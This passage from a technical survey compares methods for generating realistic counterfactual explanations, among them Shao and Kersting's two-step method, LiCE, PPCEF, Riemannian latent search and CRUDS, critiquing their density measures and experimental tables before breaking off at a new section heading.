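Computing the density exactly requires restricting the model's form. Shao and Kersting use a version that divides the features into two random halves. For the digits, they repeat this with 19 different divisions and give each half 20 possible distributions. Each class then has a mixture of $19\times20\times20=7{,}600$ components, and within each component the pixels vary independently. A VAE's decoder can represent strokes that bend and shift continuously, whereas this mixture has to approximate them with a finite number of patterns.

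### Two gradient steps

Shao and Kersting train one network $S$ with a separate density $S(x|y)$ for each class $y$. It classifies an input by Bayes' rule, so it serves as both the classifier and the density model. To turn an input of class $y$ into class $y'$, they first take a step that makes the new class more likely relative to the old one:

$$u=x+\epsilon_1\nabla_x\bigl[\log S(x|y')-\log S(x|y)\bigr].$$

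The result often looks like neither class. A second step then moves it towards higher density:

$$x'=u+\epsilon_2\nabla_u S(u).$$

As printed, the second step would hardly move an image. The gradient of a density equals the density times the gradient of its logarithm, and at a log-density of −735 the density is about $10^{-319}$. Since the reported step size is only 1, the program presumably uses the gradient of the logarithm instead.

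Although the two researchers criticise VAEs for ruling out an explicit density constraint, their own method doesn't impose one. It takes a single step towards higher density without checking whether $S(x')$ exceeds a threshold. This second step raises the density of all classes combined, so it can move the input back towards its original class, and the method doesn't check the class again afterwards. Using $S(u|y')$ in the second step would reduce this risk.

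They compared the method with the Wachter search, CEM and FACE. FACE returns a real training example that it can reach through a chain of similar examples. The bird data are features that a pretrained network extracted from photographs.

| Dataset | Measure | Wachter | CEM | FACE | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | log-density | −738.5 | −735.1 | −733.7 | −725.1 |
| MNIST digits | success rate | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
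| MNIST digits | seconds | 181 | 216 | 281 | 27 |
| German credit | log-density | −50.6 | −43.6 | −43.8 | −41.7 |
| German credit | success rate | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| German credit | seconds | 59 | 97 | 757 | 21 |
| Adult | log-density | −114.2 | −97.0 | −96.3 | −96.4 |
| Adult | success rate | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Adult | seconds | 52 | 57 | 1,722 | 10 |
| Birds | log-density | −4,593.9 | −4,505.0 | −4,502.0 | −4,501.2 |
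| Birds | success rate | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Birds | seconds | 65 | 468 | 63 | 16 |

The two steps ran 5 to 29 times as fast as CEM and gave the highest densities on three of the four datasets. But on MNIST, 29% of the results missed the target class. CEM's success rates are not directly comparable, because Shao and Kersting counted any change of class as a success for CEM.

### What the densities measured

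The network that scores the counterfactuals is also the classifier they explain and the function that the second step optimizes. The other methods were scored on a density they had never used, so the comparison mainly shows that optimizing for a score raises it. CEM also ran with a very small weight on its autoencoder penalty. Shao and Kersting name REVISE, C-CHVAE and CLUE among the methods the objection applies to, but the experiments include none of them.

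The digit scores are a further reason to doubt that this density is a good test of realism. FACE returns real digits, and their average log-density was −733.7. The two-step counterfactuals were typically about 5,000 times as dense. CEM's results, which the two researchers describe as "quite wiggly and noisy", were still about a quarter as dense as real digits, so the density barely separates noisy digits from real ones.

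A German credit example lists the changes for three applicants, two who owned their homes and one who rented. Adding the changes to the original records gives almost the same housing values for all three: 0.22 for renting, 0.61 for owning and 0.17 for living free of charge. The two other attributes in the example also become identical. Each real applicant has only one housing status, so the second step seems to produce averages over a group.

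This is expected if the leaves are Gaussians with a variance of 1. The gradient of such a leaf's log-density is its mean minus the current value, so a step of size 1 lands on the mean. The scores also fit this explanation, since a Gaussian of this kind over 784 pixels has a maximum log-density of −720.4, close to the −725.1 that the method reached on MNIST. The second step therefore seems to replace most of the input with a typical pattern, which would explain why the digits look smooth and clean. Shao and Kersting did not report the distance from the original inputs.

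Using one network for both classification and density also limits the classifier. Its accuracy was 98% on the digits, but 74% on Adult and 69% on German credit, both about the same as always predicting the more common class. The method could instead explain an ordinary neural network, with a separate sum-product network for the density, but the experiments didn't include this version.

### A guaranteed threshold with Gaussian mixtures

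Artelt and Hammer had already enforced an explicit threshold in 2020. They look for the nearest input that gets the desired class and satisfies $\hat p_{y'}(x')\ge\delta$, where $\hat p_{y'}$ is an estimate of the density among examples of that class. Their estimate is a mixture of $m$ Gaussians. The region where a mixture exceeds $\delta$ can have an awkward shape, so they replace the sum of the components with its largest term:

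$$\max_j \pi_j\mathcal N(x|\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\;\le\;\sum_{j=1}^m \pi_j\mathcal N(x|\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\;\le\; m\,\max_j \pi_j\mathcal N(x|\mu_j,\Sigma_j).$$

The region where a single term of the mixture exceeds $\delta$ is an ellipsoid, which is convex. The method finds the nearest suitable point in each ellipsoid and keeps the closest of these points. With softmax regression or a decision tree as the classifier, each search is a convex problem, so a solver can find the best solution or show that none exists. Any counterfactual it returns has a density of at least $\delta$ under the mixture. Like the ELBO, the largest term gives a lower bound, but it underestimates the log-density by at most $\log m$, while the ELBO's gap has no such limit.

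In their experiments, Artelt and Hammer set $\delta$ to the median density of the training examples in the target class. To score the results, they used a kernel density estimator, which places a small Gaussian on every training example, rather than the model that supplied the constraint. With softmax regression on handwritten digits, the constraint raised the median log-density from −164.0 to −112.4, but the median distance from the original input tripled. On wine data, the log-density rose from −82.3 to −37.6 and the distance from 5.2 to 49.6. The constraint added little computation time, for example raising it from 30 to 70 milliseconds per input.

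The median is a strict threshold, since half of the real examples in the target class fail it. A lower threshold would still exclude the oddest inputs, with less effect on the distance. The approach also doesn't cover neural network classifiers, and it doesn't handle categories well. Gaussian mixtures are hard to fit in many dimensions, so the pair first reduced the number of dimensions on four of the five datasets, to 40 for the digits.

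### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow can fit more complicated shapes. It passes a Gaussian code $z$ through a series of invertible functions $f_1,\dots,f_K$ to produce an input. Each input then comes from exactly one code, so there is no integral to compute. With $z_k$ for the output of the $k$th function, and $z_0=z$, the log-density for class $y$ is

$$\log p(x|y)=\log p(z)-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial z_{k-1}}\right| .$$

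The determinants measure how much each function stretches the space. If a function spreads the codes over ten times the volume, the density falls by a factor of ten. A latent search that uses only the prior density of a code omits this correction.

Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, use such a model in their method, PPCEF. It minimises

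$$d(x,x')+\lambda\Bigl[\max\{0.5+\varepsilon-f_{y'}(x'),0\}+\max\{\delta-p(x'|y'),0\}\Bigr],$$

where $f_{y'}$ is the classifier's probability for the desired class and $\varepsilon$ is a small margin. Both penalties disappear once the candidate meets the conditions, after which only the distance matters. $\delta$ is again the median density of the training data. The method has no formal guarantee, but with $\lambda=100$ nearly all results passed the threshold.

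The comparison included CEM and Van Looveren and Klaise's method, which adds a pull towards typical examples to CEM's penalty. Both use plain autoencoders. REVISE, C-CHVAE and CLUE were again absent, so PPCEF's results say little about methods that use VAEs. With logistic regression as the classifier, three of the seven datasets gave these results:

| Dataset | Method | Above threshold | Local outlier factor | Distance | Seconds for test set |
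|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law students | CEM | 26% | 1.26 | 0.33 | 368 |
| Law students | Penalty and typical examples | 49% | 1.07 | 0.23 | 1,974 |
| Law students | PPCEF | 100% | 1.03 | 0.37 | 2.4 |
| Digits | CEM | 1% | 1.23 | 5.28 | 852 |
| Digits | Penalty and typical examples | 11% | 1.09 | 2.53 | 1,946 |
| Digits | PPCEF | 100% | 1.12 | 8.27 | 8.7 |
| Wine | CEM | 0% | 1.35 | 1.20 | 81 |
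| Wine | Penalty and typical examples | 1% | 1.08 | 0.82 | 191 |
| Wine | PPCEF | 100% | 1.01 | 1.65 | 2.0 |

The share above the threshold has the same weakness as Shao and Kersting's densities, since it comes from the flow that PPCEF optimises. PPCEF's lead is much smaller on the local outlier factor, which doesn't depend on the flow. On the digits, PPCEF does slightly worse than the method with typical examples, although PPCEF's counterfactuals are more than three times as far from the original inputs. PPCEF is also much faster, but it processes the whole test set at once, while the other methods handle one input at a time.

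The same experiments show how much a density guarantee depends on the density model used. Artelt and Hammer's method is designed to keep every counterfactual above the median density under its own Gaussian mixture, but at most 40% of its counterfactuals passed the flow's threshold on any dataset. On HELOC, the home-loan data, the method returned no counterfactuals.

PPCEF needs a differentiable classifier, and Wielopolski and colleagues tested it only on numerical features. A flow does not naturally assign a density to categories such as housing or occupation. One could fit the flow to learned embeddings, which represent each record as a continuous vector, but the threshold would then apply to the density of the embeddings. That density depends on how the encoder stretches the space, just as the density of an income depends on its unit.

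### Density along the whole path

An applicant may have to pass through a sparse region to reach a dense one. Valero-Leal, Larrañaga and Bielza (2025), in *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning*, therefore consider the density along the way as well as at the end. They look for a path $\gamma(t)$ from the factual input to the counterfactual with the smallest total cost

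$$\int -\log p(\gamma(t))\,\lVert\gamma'(t)\rVert\,dt ,$$

where $\gamma$ now stands for a path and not a threshold. Sparse regions are expensive to cross, so the path tends to go around them. The endpoint must also pass a log-likelihood threshold that the user sets. FACE pursues the same aim but moves only between real training records, whereas this method can use any point and doesn't reveal anyone's record.

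The density $p$ depends on the units of the features and can be greater than 1. Where it is, its negative logarithm is below zero, so a longer path through that region would lower the total cost. Rescaling the features or adding a constant could prevent this, but would also change how strongly the path avoids sparse regions.

Valero-Leal and colleagues model the density with either a flow or a Bayesian network. The Bayesian network's graph shows which variables depend on which, which helps users inspect the model. But their network makes each feature a linear function of others plus Gaussian noise, so the density within each class is a single multivariate Gaussian and cannot represent two separate groups of approved applicants. The search is also demanding, because a genetic algorithm has to choose $n(v+1)$ numbers for each explanation, where $n$ is the number of features and $v$ is the number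 of intermediate points.

### Sum-product networks inside an integer program

*Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (Němeček, Pevný and Mareček, 2024) introduces LiCE, a method that handles categories and enforces a density threshold. LiCE describes both the classifier and the sum-product network with linear equations and inequalities, some of whose variables must be whole numbers. A solver then finds the nearest record that satisfies all of them. Categories are encoded with whole-number variables, so the record cannot show a person owning 0.61 of a home. Rules such as "age cannot fall" are added as further constraints.

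Linear constraints cannot express the network exactly. In logarithms a product becomes a sum, which is linear, but a weighted sum becomes the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. LiCE replaces it with its largest term, as Artelt and Hammer did for Gaussian mixtures:

$$\log\sum_a w_a e^{o_a}\;\ge\;\max_a\,(o_a+\log w_a),$$

where $o_a$ is the log-density from child $a$ and $w_a$ is its weight. At each node, this step adds an error of at most the logarithm of the number of children. So even this method optimises a lower bound, although a tight one. On three datasets the average error in the log-likelihood was between 0.09 and 0.53, and anyone can compute the exact value afterwards.

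Unlike the earlier studies, the one by Němeček and colleagues includes C-CHVAE. They explained a neural network's decisions on Give Me Some Credit, Adult and German credit. They tested LiCE with a threshold at the median likelihood of the training records, and the same integer program without a density constraint. The results below cover only the people for whom every method compared found a valid counterfactual (254, 55 and 56 people, respectively).

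| Dataset | Method | Log-likelihood | Distance | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | C-CHVAE | −25.8 | 18.2 | 8.3 |
| Give Me Some Credit | No density constraint | −27.1 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| Give Me Some Credit | LiCE, median threshold | −18.3 | 11.1 | 4.3 |
| Adult | C-CHVAE | −17.3 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| Adult | No density constraint | −15.8 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Adult | LiCE, median threshold | −12.5 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
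| German credit | C-CHVAE | −32.1 | 12.9 | 6.6 |
| German credit | No density constraint | −34.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| German credit | LiCE, median threshold | −29.8 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

LiCE's counterfactuals were more likely than C-CHVAE's on every dataset, and also closer to the original record. C-CHVAE therefore moved records further than necessary for the likelihood it achieved, at least as measured by the sum-product network. The distances and the numbers of changed features are the strongest part of the result because they don't depend on that network.

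The likelihood results call for more caution because they are again computed with the network that LiCE optimises. The integer programs also produced up to ten counterfactuals per person, and the team kept the one with the highest likelihood under that network, while C-CHVAE produced only one. This selection may explain why the version without a density constraint beat C-CHVAE on Adult. C-CHVAE also ran mostly with default settings and found valid counterfactuals for only 13% of people on Adult and 12% on German credit, although it had near-perfect validity in the benchmark by Furman and colleagues.

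LiCE's main drawback is its speed. On Give Me Some Credit, it found a counterfactual within the two-minute limit for only 60% of people, while C-CHVAE typically took half a second. Setting the threshold at the lower quartile reduced LiCE's typical time to 19 seconds, and it found a counterfactual for everyone. These counterfactuals had an average log-likelihood of −27.0, so they were no more likely than C-CHVAE's, but their average distance fell to 5.8. LiCE also requires a classifier that linear constraints can describe, such as a tree ensemble or a network with ReLU units.

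Němeček and colleagues did not use Gaussian mixtures or flows because neither handles categories naturally, and flows also contain smooth nonlinear functions that are hard to express with linear constraints. They did not use autoregressive models, which predict each feature from the ones before it, because these usually need large neural networks that are also hard to express with linear constraints. Autoregressive models do have exact likelihoods and can handle categories. The objections to flows and autoregressive models concern the solver more than the density. PPCEF shows that a gradient search with a flow is fast, but such a search can stop at a poor solution.

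### A test against known probabilities

Němeček and colleagues tested LiCE on artificial data generated from three Bayesian networks with 8, 37 and 76 variables. They therefore knew the true probability of every record and could use it to evaluate LiCE by a measure that no method had optimised. They trained the classifier and the sum-product network on 10,000 records from each Bayesian network, then generated counterfactual explanations for new records.

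LiCE found a valid counterfactual for every record, while C-CHVAE did so for 47%, 27% and 56% of records on the three sources. But the average true probabilities of their valid counterfactuals were much closer than one might expect from their scores on real data. On the smallest source, the averages were 0.24 for LiCE with the median threshold and 0.16 for C-CHVAE. On the mid-sized source, C-CHVAE was slightly ahead, with 0.0030 against 0.0028. These averages cover different records, since C-CHVAE failed on many that LiCE handled.

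When the team compared only records on which all the methods succeeded, LiCE with a threshold still ranked first on the two smaller sources, but its lead was not statistically significant. It ranked poorly on the largest source. The sum-product network's log-likelihoods had correlations with the true ones of at least 0.95 on seven of eight artificial sources and 0.79 on the eighth, which had 223 variables. But those correlations were measured on ordinary records, and a search for high-scoring records may find ones whose likelihood the network overestimates. With 76 variables there are at least $2^{76}$ possible records, and the team suspects that 10,000 examples were too few to learn the distribution well.

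## The case for a better-organised latent space

An exact density lets a search check how common a candidate is, but it doesn't improve the codes a latent search moves through. Some researchers therefore keep the autoencoder and try to arrange its codes better, so that a search tends to end among common inputs even if it never computes a density. Ordinary VAE training doesn't guarantee such an arrangement, because the likelihood depends on which inputs the model produces, regardless of which codes produce them.

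### Equal likelihoods from very different codes

Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, look separately at the ELBO's two terms, averaged over the data. They call the reconstruction loss the distortion $D$ and the KL divergence from the prior the rate $R$, so the average ELBO is

$$-(D+R).$$

The rate also limits how much a code can reveal about its input. At a rate of zero, every input has the same distribution of codes, so codes can't be used to tell inputs apart.

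Suppose one model has a distortion of 80 and a rate of 10, and another has a distortion of 90 and a rate of 0. Both have an ELBO of −90. A code in the first model can carry enough information to distinguish about 22,000 equally likely inputs. In the second, the decoder ignores the code, a failure known as posterior collapse. A latent search is then useless because the decoder's Jacobian is zero, so REVISE's gradient steps leave the record unchanged, and all the codes that C-CHVAE samples decode to the same distribution.

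Alemi and colleagues produced this failure with a small artificial dataset in which each observation came from a binary variable plus noise, so an ideal code would carry 0.5 units of information about the observation. Training on the ELBO reproduced the distribution of the data almost perfectly, but the rate was only 0.0002, which shows that a model can fit the density very well while its codes carry almost no information about the data. When they instead minimised the distortion while holding the rate near 0.5, the model fitted the data equally well and recovered the two groups in roughly the right proportions. Dozens of random starting points gave essentially the same results.

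They also trained one architecture on handwritten digits with different weights on the rate. A weight of 1 gives the ordinary ELBO.

| Weight on rate | Rate | Distortion | ELBO | What the code preserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | −161 | Nearly every pixel |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | −128 | The digit and its style |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | −80.3 | The digit and its stroke width |
| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | −80.6 | Nothing (an 8 came back as a 3) |

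The last two models differ by only 0.3 in ELBO, although one has useful codes and the other has none. A high rate doesn't prove that codes are useful either. *Dueling Decoders* (2019) warns that both rate and distortion may be poor guides to whether a code preserves an input's meaning, such as the digit shown in an image.

Complete collapse is less likely in the VAEs that counterfactual methods use. The decoder in the digit test predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, so it can draw a whole digit without using the latent code. The decoders of REVISE and C-CHVAE treat features as independent given the code. If such a decoder ignored the code, the model would treat features such as income and savings as unrelated and fit the data badly.

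Part of the code can still collapse. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* that collapse occurs when the decoder's variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, the variance in the direction where the data vary most. Suppose income and savings each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The variance is 1.9 in the direction where they rise together and 0.1 in the direction where one rises and the other falls. If the decoder's variance is 2, the code of a linear VAE carries no information about the data. If it is 1, the code records how far income and savings rise together but not how they differ. A latent search could then never produce a counterfactual in which an applicant saves more from the same income.

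*λ-VAE* (2026) describes this kind of split between active and inactive coordinates as both a sign of collapse and a cause of more. As a remedy, Alemi and colleagues propose putting less weight on the rate. Song, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, add a loss for reconstructing the code itself. They also define collapse locally, for individual inputs, which matters for recourse because a good average rate is weak evidence about any one applicant's code.

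*A Testable Certificate for Constant Collapse in Teacher-Guided VAEs* (2026) points out that researchers usually notice collapse only after training, and proposes a test for the extreme case in which every input gets the same code. In that case, any predictor that sees only the code must give the same output for every input, so a predictor that beats the best constant rules it out. Researchers could apply the same idea before a latent search by checking whether the codes predict the explained model's decisions better than a constant does.

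### Where the codes lie

Even informative codes may not lie where the prior is high. The aggregated posterior is the distribution of codes that results from encoding the whole dataset:

$$q(z)=\int q(z|x)\,p(x)\,dx .$$

Suppose the code has one coordinate, and half of all applicants have codes near −1 and the other half near 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group. The codes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.04, almost the same as a standard Gaussian prior. The prior density is 1.6 times as high at 0 as at 1, but the density of real codes is about 130,000 times as high at 1 as at 0.

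A penalty on distance from the centre of the prior would pull a search into this gap. *GenFacts* (2025), which explains time-series classifications, uses such a penalty in its latent search. It also starts the search from the average code of nearby examples in the target class instead of the original input's code, which led to more successes and faster convergence. Starting among real codes may partly offset the penalty's pull into the gap.

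*CoVAE* (2025) calls the mismatch the prior hole problem, because some regions with high prior density don't decode to realistic inputs. *Distribution Matching Variational AutoEncoder* (2025) explains that the KL term doesn't prevent this because it compares each input's distribution of codes with the prior separately and doesn't explicitly constrain the mixture of these distributions. According to *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs* (2025), giving the KL term more weight shrinks the holes but also pushes the model towards collapse. In the digit tests by Alemi and colleagues, a weight of 0.1 produced excellent reconstructions but very poor new digits. A single weight is therefore unlikely to prevent both holes and collapse.

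Dai and Wipf (2019), in *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models*, trace the mismatch to the objective itself. Let $d$ be the number of features and $r$ the number of dimensions of the data manifold. As reconstruction improves, the decoder's variance $s^2$ can shrink, and the average ELBO grows roughly as

$$-\tfrac12(d-r)\log s^2,$$

however the data are distributed along the manifold. For images with 784 pixels near a 10-dimensional manifold, halving the variance raises the ELBO by about 268. Making a typical real image a thousand times too rare costs only about 7. Training therefore has a much stronger incentive to locate the manifold precisely than to learn which parts of it are crowded. A density constraint needs exactly the information that training neglects.

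This incentive disappears when the data fill the whole space ($r=d$). Dai and Wipf prove that, with sufficiently flexible networks, reaching the best possible ELBO then requires the model to match the true distribution. Records with a few continuous fields may come close to this case, so the objection is probably stronger for images than for loan forms. Many VAEs keep $s^2$ fixed, which limits the incentive but can blur the reconstructions and loosen the bound.

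Their remedy is to encode every training input with the first VAE, draw a code $z$ for each, and train a second, much smaller VAE to model these codes with a further code $u$. To generate an input, they draw $u$ from a Gaussian, decode it to $z$, and decode $z$ to $x$. The favourable case applies to the second VAE because the first fills any coordinates it doesn't need with noise, so its codes fill their space. A plain autoencoder doesn't do this, so it can replace the first VAE only if the code has about as many coordinates as the manifold has dimensions.

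Dai and Wipf judged the generated images by Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares features of generated and real images (lower is better). Adding the second stage to a VAE with a learned variance reduced the distance from 54.5 to 12.6 on handwritten digits and from 60.5 to 44.4 on celebrity photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it fell only from 76.7 to 72.9. Part of the improvement on digits reflects a weak baseline, since a one-stage VAE with a different reconstruction loss reached 16.6. Training the two stages together gave no benefit, because the extra parameters then served to improve reconstruction.

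These scores measure images generated from scratch, whereas a counterfactual search usually starts from a real person's code. The main benefit for such a search would be a model of which codes are common. REVISE, C-CHVAE and CLUE don't use such a model, although Antorán and colleagues used a two-stage model to generate the artificial data for testing CLUE.

According to *CoVAE*, fitting a separate generative model to the codes has since become a widespread solution, but it requires extra computation and slows sampling. Another option is to change the prior. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) cites a result by Tomczak and Welling that the aggregated posterior is the prior that maximises the ELBO for a given encoder. Using this posterior directly as the prior overfits the training records, so Tomczak and Welling approximate it with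 a mixture based on a small number of learned artificial inputs.

### Measuring distance through the decoder

C-CHVAE and δ-CLUE measure the straight-line distance between codes, which can misrepresent how much the record changes. Suppose a decoder turns a one-number code into an annual income of $10e^z$ thousand pounds. Moving the code from 0 to 1 raises the income from £10,000 to £27,000. Moving it from 2 to 3 raises the income from £74,000 to £201,000, but C-CHVAE would treat the two moves as equally large.

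The decoder's Jacobian $J$ can correct this. A small step $dz$ changes the record by $J\,dz$, and the squared length of this change is

$$dz^{\top}J^{\top}J\,dz .$$

The matrix $M(z)=J^{\top}J$ is a Riemannian metric, a rule for measuring length that varies from place to place. The length of a path $z(t)$ is $\int\sqrt{\dot z^{\top}M(z)\,\dot z}\,dt$, where $\dot z$ is its velocity, and the shortest path between two codes may be curved. This length depends on how the features in the record are measured, so using it requires deciding how far apart two occupations are, a question Pawelczyk and colleagues had tried to avoid.

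The same matrix converts a density of codes into a density along the manifold. If no two codes decode to the same point,

$$\rho(g(z))=\frac{q(z)}{\sqrt{\det(J^{\top}J)}} .$$

In the income example, the decoder stretches the space 20 times as much at 3 as at 0, so equally common codes correspond to incomes 20 times less dense. With a model of $q(z)$, a latent search could therefore apply a threshold to $\rho$. A second VAE would provide only a bound on $q(z)$, but a normalising flow fitted to the codes could compute its own estimate exactly. This would combine a better model of the codes with an explicit density constraint.

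*Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* uses the metric differently. $J^{\top}J$ alone doesn't make sparse regions expensive, since crossing a gap costs the same as travelling equally far through a crowd. The method therefore uses a decoder that outputs both a mean and a standard deviation $\sigma(z)$ for each feature, and measures length by

$$M(z)=J_\mu^{\top}J_\mu+J_\sigma^{\top}J_\sigma .$$

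Here $J_\mu$ and $J_\sigma$ are the Jacobians of the mean and the standard deviation. A special network keeps $\sigma$ small near the codes of training records and makes it increase with distance from them. This increase makes a path that leaves the data longer under the metric.

The search minimises the classifier's loss with steps

$$z'=z-\eta\,\frac{M^{-1}v}{\lVert M^{-1}v\rVert},$$

where $v$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the code. If the gradient is equally strong in two directions, but $M$ is 100 in one and 1 in the other, nearly the whole step goes in the cheaper direction. Every step has the same length in latent space, however, so the metric changes the direction of the search but not its speed. With a one-number code, where the search can only go forwards or backwards, the metric would have no effect.

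This is a soft preference for staying near the data, and the paper describes leaving the data as "possible, but expensive". The preference also doesn't enforce a density. The slope of $\sigma$ shows where training codes run out, but a small $\sigma$ doesn't distinguish a region with a few codes from one with thousands. The VAE's prior can't make up for this, because the KL term had a weight of only 0.0001 in training.

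### Tests of the Riemannian search

The first test used points on a curved surface with a hole in the middle. Ordinary gradient search in the VAE's latent space crossed the hole, while the Riemannian search went around it. A search in the latent space of a normalising flow also crossed the hole. A flow can compute exact densities, but this search didn't use them to avoid the hole.

The other tests used the Adult and Give Me Some Credit datasets, with latent codes of five numbers. The table gives averages after 100 steps. The middle version for each dataset also penalises distance from the original record, as REVISE does.

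| Dataset | Search | Distance to nearest real record | Total change to record | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Ordinary | 0.33 | 3.37 | 99% |
| Adult | Ordinary, distance penalty | 0.13 | 1.72 | 99% |
| Adult | Riemannian | 0.06 | 1.44 | 96% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Ordinary | 0.026 | 1.79 | 100% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Ordinary, distance penalty | 0.025 | 1.43 | 97% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Riemannian | 0.021 | 1.52 | 92% |

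The improvement on Adult was large, but the distance penalty alone achieved much of it. On Give Me Some Credit, the Riemannian search ended only slightly closer to real records and failed more often.

Running the searches for a fixed number of steps also favours the Riemannian search. REVISE stops when the decision changes, but these searches continued past that point. On Adult, the ordinary search had changed 99% of decisions after 50 steps, at an average distance of 0.20 from the nearest record, and it then moved further away. The Riemannian search had changed only 70% by then. The researchers therefore also compared the searches at equal classifier confidence. On Adult, the Riemannian search still stayed closer to the data but needed more steps.

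These distances don't measure density, and the method depends on a reliable $\sigma$. According to the paper, existing ways of learning $\sigma$ work only in low-dimensional spaces. Jacobians also take a lot of computation for complex decoders. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) continues work on the idea; geodesics are the shortest paths under such a metric.

### A separate code for the outcome: CRUDS

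Labels can give the latent space structure that inputs alone may not. Clapham et al. (2026), in *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models*, describe VAEs whose prior depends on extra information such as the class. This can make the codes identifiable, meaning the data determine them up to a simple transformation. They cite a proof by Wang and Cunningham that identifiable codes cannot collapse.

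*CRUDS* (Downs, Chu and colleagues, 2020) uses labels to divide the latent code into two parts: $w$, which carries what predicts the outcome, and $z$, which carries everything else about the person. In the main experiments, $w$ is a single number with a Gaussian prior centred at −1 for the bad outcome and 1 for the good one. Training maximises a joint ELBO for inputs and labels, and penalises any label information that remains in $z$.

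To advise an applicant, CRUDS samples $z$ from the encoder's distribution for that person and $w$ from the prior for the good outcome. It decodes each pair, discards results that break known rules, for example by lowering the person's age, and uses a decision tree to summarise the rest as a list of options. The search doesn't follow the classifier's gradient, so it can't stop just across the decision boundary, where Downs and colleagues show that REVISE can end up in a sparse region.

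They tested CRUDS on a sample of credit records with a logistic regression classifier. The rules required, for example, that the largest bill in six months be at least as large as the latest one. As a further comparison, they trained the same kind of divided VAE but moved $w$ gradually until the classifier's decision changed. All three methods always produced valid counterfactuals.

| Measure | REVISE | Gradual change of $w$ | CRUDS |
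|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of rules met | 69% | 82% | 100% |
| Distance from original record | 1.41 | 1.28 | 4.03 |
| Classifier's probability of good outcome | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.88 |

The 100% may come partly from discarding samples that break the rules. The middle column has no such filter, so it is better evidence for the latent space itself. There, moving only $w$ met more rules than REVISE did, with a slightly smaller change and the same classifier probability. The rest of CRUDS's lead came with counterfactuals nearly three times as far from the original record.

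Even the 100% figure calls for caution. One rule requires age to rise whenever the total number of months overdue falls, since time has to pass. In the example that Downs and colleagues print, CRUDS reduces the months overdue from 11 to 0 while the client's age stays at 53. This satisfies the rule only if the increase in age was too small to show after rounding.

CRUDS is more closely tied to density than a gradient search is. If its model is accurate, people with common combinations of features appear among the samples more often than people with rare ones. The summary also lists the most likely options first. But CRUDS has no threshold, and an applicant with unusual traits in $z$ keeps them. Because CRUDS samples $w$ from the prior, it also depends on how well the prior matches the aggregated posterior. Downs and colleagues tuned the training for this match, but checked it by eye in the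 simpler models.

Using labels also has drawbacks. CRUDS learns from recorded outcomes and doesn't need the classifier, so its counterfactuals would stay the same if a bank replaced its classifier with a worse one. They can also reflect correlations that aren't causal. In one artificial dataset, a hidden credit score raised the chance of a loan and lowered savings, so savings appeared harmful even though they helped. CRUDS's counterfactuals satisfied the rule that savings should rise with income in only 2% of cases, compared with 45% for REVISE. For one applicant, CRUDS raised income from 60,000 to 104,435 and lowered savings from −1,446 to −17,155.

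In *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space*, Zhao, Broelemann and Kasneci (2023) train on the explained model's own predictions instead of recorded outcomes. Their encoder is trained against a second network that predicts the model's output from the code, which forces the encoder to leave that information out. The decoder receives the code and a desired prediction, such as a higher credit score. The method raises the desired prediction gradually and checks each result with the model. During training, another network learns to tell reconstructions from real inputs, which pushes the decoder towards realistic outputs, but the method doesn't measure the density of the final counterfactual.

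### Training the classifier and the VAE together

*Generating Efficiently Realistic Counterfactual Explanations* (Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues, 2026) describes VCNet, which trains a classifier jointly with a conditional VAE that models the distribution of every class. Because the model learns to generate counterfactuals during training, it does not need a separate optimisation for each person. A second version, ImmutableVCNet, handles features that people cannot change.

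The range of an ordinary decoder also includes typical members of the wrong class and everything between the classes. Conditioning on the class addresses this weakness, so a counterfactual from VCNet should resemble members of the class it moves to. Training encourages this resemblance but does not guarantee it, and a conditional VAE can produce rare members of a class as well as common ones.

Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*, go further and build the classifier out of the latent space. Each class has a Gaussian distribution of codes, whose mean serves as a prototype, and the classifier compares a code with these distributions. If the Gaussians have equal covariances, the log-odds between two classes are a linear function, $f(z)=a^{\top}z+b$. A move along $a$ to any desired log-odds $t$ then needs no search:

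$$z'=z+\frac{t-f(z)}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\,a .$$

The formula contains no density term, so requiring high confidence can push the code beyond the data, to a point that isn't typical of the target class. Suppose the code $z$ is one number, the prototypes are at −1 and 1, both Gaussians have a variance of 1, and the classes are equally common. The log-odds are then $2z$, so a confidence of 99.9% requires a code of about 3.5. This is 2.5 standard deviations past the prototype, where the density of codes in the target class is about 20 times lower than at its centre.

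Both designs require an organisation to adopt a new classifier. They can't explain a classifier that a bank already uses unless the bank trains a VAE to imitate it, and the explanation would then describe the imitation. In return, the counterfactuals come from the same latent space as the decisions, so there is no separately trained VAE to introduce its own mistakes about what separates the classes.

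### Clusters for each predicted class: L-GMVAE and LAPACE

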